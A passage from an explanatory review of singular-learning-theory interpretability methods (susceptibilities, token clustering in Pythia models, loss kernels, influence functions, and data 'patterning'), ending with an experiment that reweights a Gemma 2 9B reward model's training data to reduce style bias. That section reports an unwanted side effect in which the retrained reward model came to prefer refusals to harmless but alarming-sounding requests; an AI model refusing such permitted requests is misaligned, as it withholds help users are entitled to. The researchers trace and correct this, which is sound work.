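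Part of this agreement may come from the formula used to estimate susceptibilities. It includes the average loss on each token when all the network's weights vary, and this term is the same for every head apart from a scale factor. Word endings and repeated pairs are usually easy to predict, so random changes to the weights can raise the loss more there than at the beginning of a word, which is already hard to predict. The dominant mode could therefore mostly measure how sensitive each prediction is to weight changes, and contain little information about the heads.

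The second mode accounts for far less of the variance, 1.8% in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it is more informative. Induction patterns, the repeated pairs of the "Marlow" example, lie at one end and word endings at the other. Two induction heads, two previous-token heads and one head that attends to the current token have positive values, and the other 11 heads have negative values. George Wang and colleagues had already identified the five positive heads as the model's induction circuit. Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit supports induction patterns while the remaining heads, several of which mainly help with common short phrases, oppose them.

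The third mode seems to involve brackets. Five heads have positive values in it, and earlier ablations linked three of them to predicting closing brackets. One of the other two has an unclear role, but it may handle looser kinds of pairing, such as a verb and its particle.

### How stable is the induction mode?

The mode is probably not noise, even though it has less than 2% of the variance. If the signs were random, a layer's eight heads would divide into the right two groups only about once in 128 tries, and both layers would do so together about once in 16,000. The result also held in all four copies of the model that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starting points, although different heads formed the circuit in each copy. Drawing ten fresh sets of tokens barely changed the modes.

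The redraws varied the tokens but not the sampler's settings, and Baker and colleagues say the effect of those settings on susceptibilities is still poorly understood. They also ran a second analysis, using responses to whole datasets at 29 points in training. It again separated the induction heads from the second-layer heads that handle short phrases, but it did not group the five heads of the circuit together. For example, the induction heads and the current-token head had opposite signs in its third mode.

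For two heads and two datasets, Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss after they ablated the head by replacing its output with zero, and found a negligible correlation. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain information that ablation misses, and they show a passage of legal text in which repeated phrases stand out in one head's susceptibilities but not in its ablation results. But the lack of correlation also means that ablation, a standard test of what a head does, cannot confirm what the head's susceptibility to a given token means, so the case for the method rests on the pattern across many tokens and heads.

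The researchers also knew the circuit in advance. Without that knowledge, they would have found a small mode linking repeated pairs to five particular heads. That is a good lead, but they would still have needed other experiments to learn that one head records the preceding token and another searches for a match.

The token-level measurements on the four small models took 50 hours on 16 GPUs. Measuring all 384 heads in each of two larger Pythia models, at a single point in training, cost about $2,000 for the model with 410 million weights and $5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion. Baker and colleagues see no obstacle to applying the method to models with ten billion weights, but they don't expect a simple decomposition into modes to be enough for models that have learned more complicated patterns.

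### The same responses during training

In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), George Wang and colleagues tracked susceptibilities during the training of the same kind of small transformer. They sorted tokens into categories, such as induction patterns, spaces and brackets, and averaged the heads' responses over each category. According to *Towards Spectroscopy*, these averages were small at the start of training and then grew quickly, which let the researchers watch the induction circuit emerge.

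Some growth was inevitable, because no head in an untrained network specialises in anything. These averages are useful because they show when the response to each category begins to grow and which heads account for it. An LLC curve can show that a head is changing, while the averages also suggest what kind of text it is changing in response to. The researcher has to choose the categories, though, and would miss any pattern that fits none of them.

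### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

*Towards Spectroscopy* does not use categories chosen in advance. Gordon, Baker and colleagues measured the susceptibilities of 32 components of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, to 780,000 tokens in context. This gave each token a list of 32 numbers, and they looked for groups of tokens with similar lists.

They first subtracted each token's average across the components to remove the dominant mode that all components share. Next they linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. They judged each group by its conductance, which is roughly the share of its links that lead outside the group. At a conductance of 0.1, nine-tenths of the links stay inside, while a random group has a conductance near 1. The algorithm starts from a random token, explores the links around it and keeps the surrounding group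 with the lowest conductance. It discards isolated tokens and the dense central mass, removes the tokens it has processed and starts again from another token.

This produced 510 clusters. Tokens that look identical often ended up in different clusters according to their use:

| Token | Uses found in separate clusters |
|---|---|
| * | Multiplication; italics in Markdown |
| ( | After the name of a function; before an option in a multiple-choice question |
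| / | Fractions; dates; web addresses |
| 00 | Minutes in a time; part of a hexadecimal number |

Different tokens used in the same way also clustered together. One cluster contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after the subject of a sentence, and another contains the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign. Some clusters seem to form chains. In web pages, for example, separate clusters cover the opening bracket of a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the start of the closing tag, and each part helps to predict what follows.

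#### Meaning found after the fact

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote the cluster descriptions, and the researchers checked them. They also examined 30 random clusters and found that in most of them a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens. This is encouraging, but whoever judges a cluster sees its contents before choosing the theme, and with enough freedom people can find a description for many collections of similar-looking text. One cluster of 7,071 tokens is labelled "prepositions", which is accurate but broad enough to fit many other groups.

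A description can also fit every member of a cluster without explaining why similar tokens are in other clusters. For example, three clusters contain "and" in lists and have almost identical labels. The model might make distinctions that aren't described in the labels, or the algorithm might have split one group into three. A stricter test would be to write each description from half of the cluster, then have someone who hasn't seen the other half use the description to pick out its members from among similar tokens.

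The comparison with sparse autoencoders provides some independent evidence, because autoencoder features come from activations rather than from changes to weights. No suitable autoencoders existed for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used published ones for three layers of Pythia-70M, a larger model from the same family. They counted a feature as a match if it was unusually active on the relevant token, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of the passages they checked. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a match. Almost all the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so they were not just responding to everything.

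The three autoencoders have 98,304 features in total, and fewer than 0.3% of them match a cluster. The 259 matches also include repeats, since the three clusters of "and" all match the same feature. With so many features, any sensible grouping of tokens might produce matches, particularly if the tokens in a group are all the same word or symbol. A useful baseline would be clusters made without a neural network, by grouping tokens according to their neighbours in the text.

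The models also learned from the same text, which could produce matches even if their internal mechanisms differed. The same problem affects another check, in which the researchers measured the conductance of the 510 clusters using responses from Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The clusters remained much more separate than random groups, so the groupings are not peculiar to one small network. However, tokens with the same spelling and similar surroundings would probably stay close together in any competent language model.

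When Gordon and colleagues searched for clusters in the larger models from scratch, they found between 241 and 358, fewer than in Pythia-14M, and most of the patterns were already familiar. Larger models have presumably learned more patterns, but the researchers suggest that their clusters may be harder to find because sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as models grow. They also suggest that larger models respond to more patterns at once, which would blur the clusters. The runs used 16 to 40 powerful GPUs at a time and took up to five days each.

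### Replacing the posterior with plain noise

If the method works because it follows the loss landscape, it should work less well when the changes to the weights are arbitrary. Gordon and colleagues tested this by setting nβ to zero in the sampler and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. This leaves only the distance term, so the sampled weights follow a Gaussian distribution around the trained network, with the same spread in every direction.

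| | Posterior samples | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Variety of tokens within a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance in the largest mode | 71% | 87% |

The clusters cover about 64% of the tokens with the posterior and 21% with noise (the product of the first two rows). The components also responded more alike under noise. Opening and closing quotation marks, which formed separate clusters in the main experiment, were no longer separated. Responses from the two methods were only weakly to moderately correlated.

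These differences are good evidence that the loss term affects the measurements, and they are more striking because that term was weak. The experiment used nβ = 3 and γ = 300, so by the formula given earlier for a single weight, the loss term outweighs the distance term only in directions where the curvature exceeds 100. In flatter directions, the posterior samples were almost the same as plain noise, so a fairly small number of steep directions must have produced much of the difference.

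Gordon and colleagues compared the posterior only with noise that ignores curvature, so their control does not show whether the result depends on singular geometry or just on ordinary curvature. A Gaussian distribution with less spread in the steep directions and more in the flat ones would account for ordinary curvature but none of the finer shape that SLT describes. If it also produced about 500 good clusters, researchers could get most of the benefit from classical statistics.

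The number of clusters is also a poor measure of quality, as the researchers acknowledge. Pythia-410M gave 241 clusters with the full method, fewer than the 288 that plain noise gave in a model about 30 times smaller, but this doesn't mean the larger model has less structure. Still, 288 is a lot of clusters to get from noise, so some of the groupings evidently appear whenever a researcher disturbs a trained network and records which predictions get worse together.

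### Similarity between inputs

The loss kernel is the covariance between the losses on two inputs, and computing it does not require choosing attention heads. Adam and colleagues usually divide it by the two losses' standard deviations, which turns it into a correlation between −1 and 1.

The first test used a network that should contain two separate mechanisms. A two-layer transformer learned addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. If the two tasks use entirely separate weights, the total loss is a sum of two parts with no weight in common, and the posterior is a product of two independent distributions. A change that damages addition then carries no information about division, so the theory predicts zero covariance between an addition problem and a division problem.

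Among 10,000 problems, the covariances between tasks were indeed close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. A map that places correlated problems near each other showed two clear groups and a small third one. The third contained the problems that divide zero by another number, which need no real calculation because the answer is always zero.

Adam and colleagues made the separation easier by giving each task its own symbols, so some of the weights that process the inputs were separate from the start. They also say they don't understand the network well enough to confirm that it uses separate mechanisms. The result agrees with the theory but could have other causes.

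Their larger experiment used the image classifier Inception-v1 and 10,000 images from ImageNet. ImageNet's 1,000 categories come from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The correlations followed much of this hierarchy. On a map of the correlations, animals lay apart from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and dogs, primates, birds and insects had their own regions among the animals. The researchers removed direct links between images in the same category when they drew the map, so that identical labels would not create these regions. The calculation took three hours on four GPUs, far less than the component-level work on language models.

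The map showed no coherent structure at the start of training. It then separated animals from objects, later showed large groups such as dogs, and finally showed finer distinctions.

Agreement with WordNet is reassuring, but it is an easy test to pass, because an image's loss depends on its label and a classifier that confuses two breeds of dog will often have correlated losses on their pictures. The exceptions are more interesting. Images strongly correlated with a fluffy fur coat included fluffy animals, which are far from coats in WordNet but have a similar texture. A correlation of this kind could reveal the sort of mistake described at the beginning, where a classifier recognises fish by the fingers holding them. It would identify the pictures involved without anyone having to find a unit for fingers, though a person would still have to notice what the pictures share.

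### From similarity to influence

A Bayesian influence function uses the same covariance with the sign reversed. Kreer and colleagues proposed it to trace a model's behaviour on a particular query back to the training examples responsible. Adam and colleagues explain that the influence function requires losses on two sets of data, the training examples and the queries, while the loss kernel treats all inputs alike and can include ones the model never trained on.

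The amount of computation depends mainly on how many inputs a researcher wants to compare. With 400 sampled networks, 10,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, the network processes 4.4 million inputs, in addition to the sampling itself. This yields ten million influence estimates. Classical methods avoid the sampling but need an approximate inverse of the Hessian. EK-FAC, a common choice for large language models, simplifies the Hessian enough to make inverting it practical. Baker and colleagues consider their own method comparable with EK-FAC, in that both take substantial computation and produce results that are not easy to interpret.

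The Bayesian and classical methods should give similar answers where the loss is close to quadratic, as the earlier comparison of their formulas showed. Choosing between them therefore depends on the cases where they disagree. A high correlation between their scores would not show which method is right in those cases. Finding out requires changing the training data and observing the effect on the model.

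Influence can also change during training. For example, an extra photograph of a wolf could help a half-trained classifier recognise huskies, because it teaches the network what dog-like animals look like. Later, when the network has to tell the two apart, the same photograph could make it more likely to mistake a husky for a wolf. Lee, Smith and colleagues study such changes in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), using the same covariance. If influence can change sign, a ranking calculated from the final weights may be a bad guide to which examples mattered during training.

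### What correlated losses leave open

Adam and colleagues say that their kernel measures correlation, not causation, and they recommend it for generating hypotheses. Even as a test of whether two inputs share a mechanism, it can indicate a shared mechanism where there is none or miss one that exists.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, that vary independently with equal variance. If the loss on one input changes by a + b and the loss on another by a − b, the covariance of the losses is zero even though both inputs depend on both weights, because the contributions from a and b cancel. If the posterior instead keeps a + b nearly constant, because other training examples constrain the sum, an increase in a usually comes with a decrease in b. In that case, if the loss on one input rises with a alone and the loss on another rises with b alone, the two losses will have a strong negative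 correlation, although the inputs depend on different weights.

Researchers who search through many pairs will also find some strong correlations by chance. With 400 independent draws, the estimate of a correlation that is truly zero will typically fall within about 0.05 of zero. But 10,000 inputs form about 50 million pairs, and even if none were related, around 3,000 would show a correlation above 0.2 or below -0.2. Draws from a sampling chain are not independent, so the real number could be higher. A striking pair of images found by sorting the whole list is therefore weak evidence by itself, but a broad pattern across thousands of images, such as the separation of animals from objects, is much harder to explain by chance.

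Repeating the sampling with new chains would remove many accidental pairs, but it would not help with real correlations that are misleading, like the one between a and b. Researchers need to test a prediction that could fail to find out what those correlations mean.

### Predictions from physical data

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues generated their data from simulated physical systems, so they knew exactly which rules the networks had to learn and could change the data by adjusting a single setting.

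The first system is a 16 × 16 grid in which each site is occupied with probability h. The researchers kept only grids with a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top, a property known as percolation. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on grids with h between 0.35 and 0.6 to predict the sites one by one, starting from the bottom row. Most sites have little to do with whether a path exists, but a few are critical, meaning that leaving any one of them empty would make a path impossible given the sites already filled in.

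Hitchcock and colleagues measured how the expected loss would respond to a small change in h. Over all sites, the response was negative for sparse grids and positive for dense ones, then faded towards zero as training went on. They interpret this to mean that the model first fits grids of medium density best and later becomes well calibrated across the whole range. The result is informative about the mixture of training data, but not about paths.

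By contrast, the part of the response that came from critical sites was positive at every density and largest for the sparsest grids. The researchers inferred that the model gains more from learning about paths when grids are sparse. This makes sense because a sparse grid has fewer alternative routes, so more of the path's sites must be occupied. When they retrained the model with more sparse grids, it learned percolation faster, as they had predicted.

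They also checked whether simpler measurements would have led to the same choice. The loss at each density did not rise or fall steadily with h, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to use. A third measure compares the direction that would reduce the loss at a given density with the direction that would reduce it at critical sites. It did better, ranking the densities consistently during training, but it changed sign twice while the model was learning percolation, and its curves were less clearly separated. Since this measure needs no posterior sampling, a fuller comparison would have to show how often the susceptibility, which takes more computation, leads to a better choice of data.

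The second system has no natural dial. It consists of 64 identical particles falling and colliding in a box, and a network with about 433,000 weights learned to predict their positions and speeds a short time later. To create a dial, the researchers multiplied the probability of each state x by exp(hψ(x)), where ψ(x) is the total force of all the collisions in it. Raising h makes violent states more common. The susceptibility at h = 0 is then

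χ = −Cov_w[ φ(w), Cov_x( ψ(x), ℓ(x, w) ) ],

apart from a small error. The inner covariance runs over the data and measures whether a given network makes larger errors on states with more collisions. The outer one runs over the sampled networks. Most of the cost lies in the sampling, so a researcher can try many choices of ψ, such as the number of contacts between particles, at little extra expense.

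When only the weights of the attention heads varied, the susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning that more collisions in the data would have raised the expected loss. It later became negative, as the network's errors on colliding particles fell rapidly. Attention heads are the only parts of this network that carry information between particles, so one would expect collision handling to develop there.

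When all the weights varied together, the susceptibility stayed flat despite the change. To see the new ability in the measurements, the researchers first had to know that collisions were the difficult part of the task and which components could handle them. They could also see the ability in the network's errors on colliding particles, without any sampling.

Both experiments use small networks and synthetic data, and the researchers did not systematically test how the results depend on the sampler's settings. They chose those settings by checking whether the sampled losses had levelled off, not by which susceptibilities resulted, which reduces the risk of tuning the method to produce the expected answer. Unlike the maps and clusters, the percolation experiment's interpretation led to a definite claim about which data would help, and retraining could have proved that claim wrong.

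## Changing the data and retraining

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues had to interpret a set of curves to decide which grids to add to the percolation model's training data. Wang and Murfet turned this kind of decision into a calculation, which they call patterning. A researcher states how the model's observables should change, uses measured susceptibilities to find a reweighting of the training data that should produce that change, and trains a new model on the reweighted data.

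### From a target to a reweighting

Let dμ be the list of wanted changes, one for each observable, and let dh be the list of changes in the weight on each training example. For small changes, and leaving out a constant factor, the response matrix χ connects the two:

dμ = χ·dh.

The researcher knows dμ and needs dh. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many reweightings give the same dμ. Wang and Murfet take the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum:

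dh = χ⁺·dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, the usual replacement for an inverse when a matrix is not square.

In the made-up matrix used earlier, the responses of observable A to the four examples are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and those of observable B are 1, 3, −3 and −1. To raise A by one unit without changing B, the formula increases the weight on example 1 by 3/16 and on example 3 by 1/16, and decreases the weight on example 2 by 1/16 and on example 4 by 3/16. Example 2 loses weight even though it raises A, because it raises B three times as much.

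Reweighting the data cannot achieve every target. If every example moved A and B by the same amount, no reweighting could move only one of them. If the amounts were almost the same, the formula would give a very large reweighting based on small differences, which can easily be lost in sampling noise. Wang and colleagues repeat a warning from Elliott and Murfet that a good estimate of χ does not guarantee a good estimate of χ⁺. Adding a small constant before inverting fixes this in theory, but Wang and colleagues did not try it.

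Patterning is the strongest test so far of the claim that data determines behaviour through the geometry of the loss landscape. A change in the LLC can coincide with a change in the model without causing it, and people can find a meaning for a cluster after seeing its contents. With patterning, researchers predict which way a new model will differ before they train it, so they can turn out to be wrong. The test is also demanding, because they measure the landscape close to one finished network and then predict what SGD will produce from a fresh start. Success is harder to interpret than failure, because a reweighting might work only by adding or removing obviously relevant examples, which anyone could have chosen without measuring any geometry.

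### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet began with the small two-layer transformer in which Baker and colleagues had linked the second mode of the response matrix to the induction circuit. When the target is a single mode's structure, the formula gives that mode's own data pattern as the change to make to the training data. They therefore had to raise the weight on tokens at the induction end of the second mode to strengthen the circuit, and lower it to weaken the circuit.

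The researchers measured the susceptibilities of all 16 heads to every token in about 4,000 training steps' worth of text and used the second mode to give each token a score. Tokens in strong induction patterns had scores below −2. They multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left the loss on tokens with positive scores unchanged, and used multipliers in between for the rest. They trained four models at each setting for up to about 20,000 steps, repeating the same text several times.

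With a multiplier of 0, almost no induction heads formed, and the attention heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth of their normal size. With multipliers of 2 and 4, the induction circuit formed earlier and its heads matched repeated tokens more strongly. Unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three. Wang and Murfet chose the data without reading activations, but they needed activations to check the result because they identified induction heads from attention patterns.

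Suppressing the induction tokens was not perfectly precise, because it also changed how heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. In the plots of loss on the original text, which show one model per setting, the unmodified model had the lowest loss and the model with a multiplier of 0 had the highest.

The effect is large, but one would expect it without any theory, because training does little to teach a network to complete repeated pairs if errors on them don't count toward the loss. A text search for repeated pairs, using the definition given earlier, would have found many of the same tokens. Wang and Murfet did not compare their reweighting with such a search or with a random reweighting of the same size. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. The multipliers follow the formula only loosely, since the formula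 would have lowered the weight at one end of the mode while raising it at the other.

In two further experiments, the researchers edited the training data by hand. On a map that places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together, the original model's space characters formed a "fin", arranged by how many spaces came before them. When the researchers shortened every run of spaces to one and retrained the model, the fin smeared out. When they replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, the brackets formed a new fin. Susceptibilities therefore reflect patterns in the training data, as patterning requires, but these experiments did not use the formula.

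### Choosing between two rules

The bracket task is a better test because the researchers could not get the behaviour they wanted by adding or removing examples of it. Li and colleagues had trained transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets by whether they nest properly. The training set contained 100,000 properly nested strings and 100,000 with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It contained no strings like "))((", which have equal numbers but do not nest, so a model could classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts.

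The excluded strings show which rule a network has learned. A network that checks nesting rejects them and has an out-of-distribution accuracy near 1, while a network that only counts accepts them and has accuracy near 0. Li and colleagues found that the same training set produced both kinds of network, depending partly on the random starting point.

By internal model selection, the posterior should favour the rule with the lower learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet treated the coefficients of the two solutions as the observables. To favour nesting, their target lowers its coefficient and raises that of counting by the same amount. If the two rows of the response matrix are equally large, the formula reduces to

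dh ∝ χ_count − χ_nest.

A string should gain weight if it raises the coefficient of the counting solution more than that of the nesting solution. Wang and Murfet derive this rule by assuming that the two rows are equal in size and uncorrelated, but equal size is enough. If the rows are positively correlated, the rule still holds, but the required reweighting is larger.

They measured the susceptibilities of whole networks, without singling out heads or layers. From 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained, they took the three with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy and the three with the lowest. They compared the two groups on 1,024 training strings and looked at those with the largest differences:

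- **"Almost nested"** strings, such as "(())))", nest properly except for two extra closing brackets at the end. They raised the coefficient of the nesting solution more.
- **"Almost equal"** strings, such as "))(())", have two brackets too many of one kind, and the running count of opening minus closing brackets is below zero at least as often as above it. They raised the coefficient of the counting solution more.

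The researchers wrote rules to generate more strings of each type, then replaced many of the original non-nesting strings with these new ones instead of applying the formula's weights directly. This step required judgement. Some properly nested strings were just as extreme as the "almost equal" ones, but the researchers passed over them because they could not see what those strings had in common.

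They then trained 100 networks on each dataset, combining ten random starting points with ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Expected to favour | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | Counting | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | Nesting | 0.497 |

With the extra "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The other change had a smaller effect, a rise from 0.310 to 0.497. That rise would be at least 2.7 standard errors if the runs were independent, but they shared starting points and orderings, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. Wang and Murfet suggest that the effects differ in strength because "almost nested" strings are rarer. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are "almost nested" and about 3,700 are "almost equal", so the original data already contained more "almost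 equal" strings.

#### A right answer for the wrong reason

To find out why the changes worked, Wang and Murfet took 15 of the original networks and estimated their learning coefficients on all three datasets. As predicted, the "almost nested" strings raised the coefficients of nesting networks and barely changed those of counting networks. The researchers had chosen the "almost equal" strings to raise the coefficients of counting networks, but the coefficients of all the networks fell, and those of the nesting networks fell most.

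The difference between the two solutions still moved in favour of nesting, which agrees with internal model selection, but the susceptibilities wrongly predicted how the individual coefficients would change. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. They had removed about two-thirds of the original non-nesting strings to make room for four copies of each new one.

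There may be a simpler explanation. A counting network has to detect an imbalance of two brackets in both types of string. A nesting network can often reject an "almost equal" string as soon as the running count falls below zero, while an "almost nested" string looks correct until its last two brackets. "Almost equal" strings are therefore easy for a nesting network and "almost nested" strings are hard, which roughly matches the measured coefficients. Someone who understood both rules could have chosen the same strings for this reason. Wang and Murfet did not compare their datasets with ones chosen by hand, or with random changes of the same size. Still, they used only strings on which the two rules agree to control which rule the networks learned, which is much harder than suppressing a circuit by removing the text it handles.

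### Reducing style bias in a reward model

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied patterning to Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google with nine billion weights. They trained it as a reward model on Skywork, a public dataset of human and machine preferences. Each training example is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and the loss is

ℓ = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores the model gives to the chosen and rejected responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability.

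Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers. This bias comes partly from public preference datasets, in which the longer response is the chosen one 56–63% of the time. RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts, measures the bias by presenting each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in Hard ones. Before patterning, the Gemma model was right in 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, so elaborate wrong answers usually scored higher than plainer correct ones.

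Wang and colleagues used the average losses on these three groups as observables. Their target was dμ = (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. They computed the response of each loss to all 74,508 training pairs and gave pair j the weight

ρⱼ = 1 + α·(χ⁺dμ)ⱼ,

with α = 250 setting the strength. They then trained the reward model again from the original Gemma model, using five random seeds.

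ρ was negative for 5.3% of the pairs. For these, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the absolute value of ρ as the weight, but this is not equivalent to using a negative weight. If the model already scores the originally chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the swap pushes the scores about 7.4 times (e²) as hard as a negative weight would.

They also tried a more detailed target with fifteen observables, which are the Easy, Normal and Hard losses on each of five kinds of data. These are chat, code, mathematics, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and harmless requests that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

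| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Change | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
| Change | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |

The changes are averages over the five seeds, and each Hard gain has a standard error of 1.2 points. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark with its own prompts.

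Lower accuracy on Easy is part of the aim, because a model that ignores style should do equally well on all three groups. With the three-observable target, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45.2 points to 17.0, so the model relied less on style. However, accuracy on Normal, where style gives no help, fell slightly, so the model did not become better at judging content.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects:

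| Change in accuracy | Easy, three observables | Hard, three observables | Easy, fifteen observables | Hard, fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +36.0 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | −11.4 | +13.7 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Requests to refuse | −6.3 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Harmless but alarming requests | −44.1 | +14.2 | −1.7 | +9.8 |

In chat, the simpler target removed the gap between Easy and Hard. On code, where the model had been right in only 29.1% of Hard comparisons, neither target made a clear difference.

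### Tracing a side effect to its training pairs

The three-observable target had its largest side effect on harmless requests that sound alarming. The correct response to these is an answer, which is usually much longer than a refusal. Wang and colleagues suspected that patterning had reduced the weight of training pairs that taught the model to prefer long answers to short refusals.

A search of the training data for common refusal phrases found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. The weight was negative for 27% of them, so the retrained model learned to prefer the refusal in those pairs. Almost all the pairs came from one safety dataset and involved harmless requests. Other pairs with a similar difference in length had an average weight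 of 0.56, so length accounts for about 60% of the reduction and refusals for much of the rest.

The researchers then set the weights of these 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained again. The loss of accuracy on Easy comparisons of this kind shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. This is good evidence that the pairs caused most of the problem, especially since they make up less than 3% of the data. The researchers found the cause without examining any activations. They could see from the weights which pairs patterning had suppressed, although they had to guess what to search for.

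The fifteen-observable target largely avoided the problem without this correction, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell further, possibly because the target reduced the weight of a large group of useful pairs from a collection called Magpie Ultra. According to the susceptibilities, these pairs lowered the loss in most categories but helped Easy comparisons most, which counted against them. The same target increased the weight of pairs from OffsetBias, a collection designed to counter style bias. The method had no information about where the pairs came from, so this is a reassuring sign that it can identify useful data.

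### The same weights on other models

Wang and colleagues used the weights computed for Gemma 2 9B to train three other reward models, without measuring any new susceptibilities.

| Model | Hard, three observables | Hard, fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | +8.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | +6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | +1.9 |

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, which are among Nvidia's most powerful. Given the good results within the Gemma family, a developer could save compute by calculating weights on a small model and using them to train a larger one. The gains on Llama, a model family from Meta, were less than two standard errors from zero.

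Successful transfer also suggests that the weights mainly describe the training pairs and do not depend on the exact geometry around one network. This makes the weights more useful, but it also makes it more likely that the pairs could be scored with less compute.

### Comparison with a method that reads activations

*SteerRM* changes a reward model's activations instead of its training data, so it needs no retraining. To develop the method, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used Markdown. They ran a reward model on both versions and used an existing sparse autoencoder to find the features that Markdown activated most strongly and consistently. Most of these features were in the first few layers. Whenever the reward model scored an answer, they switched off the top ten features and passed the edited activations on to the next layer.

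| Method | Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, three observables | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Patterning, fifteen observables | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| SteerRM, best main result | Tulu (Llama) | −5.5 | +10.3 | +1.6 |
| SteerRM, features found with RM-Bench | Skywork (Llama) | −6.9 | +13.2 | +2.0 |
| SteerRM, features found on the Skywork model | URM (Llama) | −11.2 | +14.2 | +0.6 |
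| SteerRM, features found on the Skywork model | Tulu (Llama) | −37.7 | +28.4 | −6.5 |

Wang and colleagues report SteerRM's strongest gain on Hard as 13.2 points and consider their own result comparable. They do not mention the last two rows, in which Sun and colleagues applied features found on one model to others. The 28.4-point gain came with a large loss of overall accuracy. On URM, however, SteerRM matched patterning's gain while overall accuracy rose slightly, and the gap between Easy and Hard fell from 30.2 points to 4.8.

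These numbers are not enough to tell which method is better, because the two teams used different reward models with different initial biases. The methods may also act on different cues. Sun and colleagues looked for features that respond to Markdown. Wang and colleagues checked how their weights correlated with surface properties of the training pairs. With three observables, the strongest correlation was with length, at only about −0.23, and among pairs of similar length the weights had almost no correlation with formatting. With fifteen observables, even the correlation with length nearly vanished. The RM-Bench Hard score combines length and formatting biases, so similar gains could come from different changes in the model.

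The results on Gemma 2 2B are closer to a direct comparison. Patterning gained 16.0 points on Hard with the transferred weights, while SteerRM gained 5.7 with autoencoders made for that model. Overall accuracy fell by 1.0 point with patterning and rose by 0.4 with SteerRM. The two reward models had different training, but autoencoders for the Gemma 2 family are publicly available, so someone could apply both methods to the same reward model.

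Collecting better data can achieve far more than either method. A Llama 3.1 8B reward model trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs gets 86.5% of Hard comparisons right. The best patterned version of Gemma 2 9B, which has the 2,112 weights set back to 1, gets 57.0% right. Patterning mainly appeals to developers who cannot collect that much data.

### Would a simpler reweighting have worked?

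Wang and colleagues tested a simple alternative to patterning that used only the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. It raised accuracy on Hard by 30.0 points but lowered it by 41.3 on Easy and by 9.4 on RewardBench 2. In the same single-run comparison, patterning raised accuracy on Hard by 12.2 points and lowered it by 13.6 on Easy and by 1.5 on RewardBench 2. Wang and colleagues conclude that their weights do more than penalise length.

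The length rule was much more aggressive, though. It gave a pair a negative weight, which swapped its labels, if the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's was only about 0.4 standard deviations above average. The researchers left the most extreme pairs alone but did not try a milder version of the rule. If its effects shrank in proportion, a version that gained 12.2 points on Hard would lose about 17 on Easy and 4 on RewardBench 2, which is worse than patterning, but not dramatically. The effects might not shrink in proportion, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned length rule might achieve a stable compromise.

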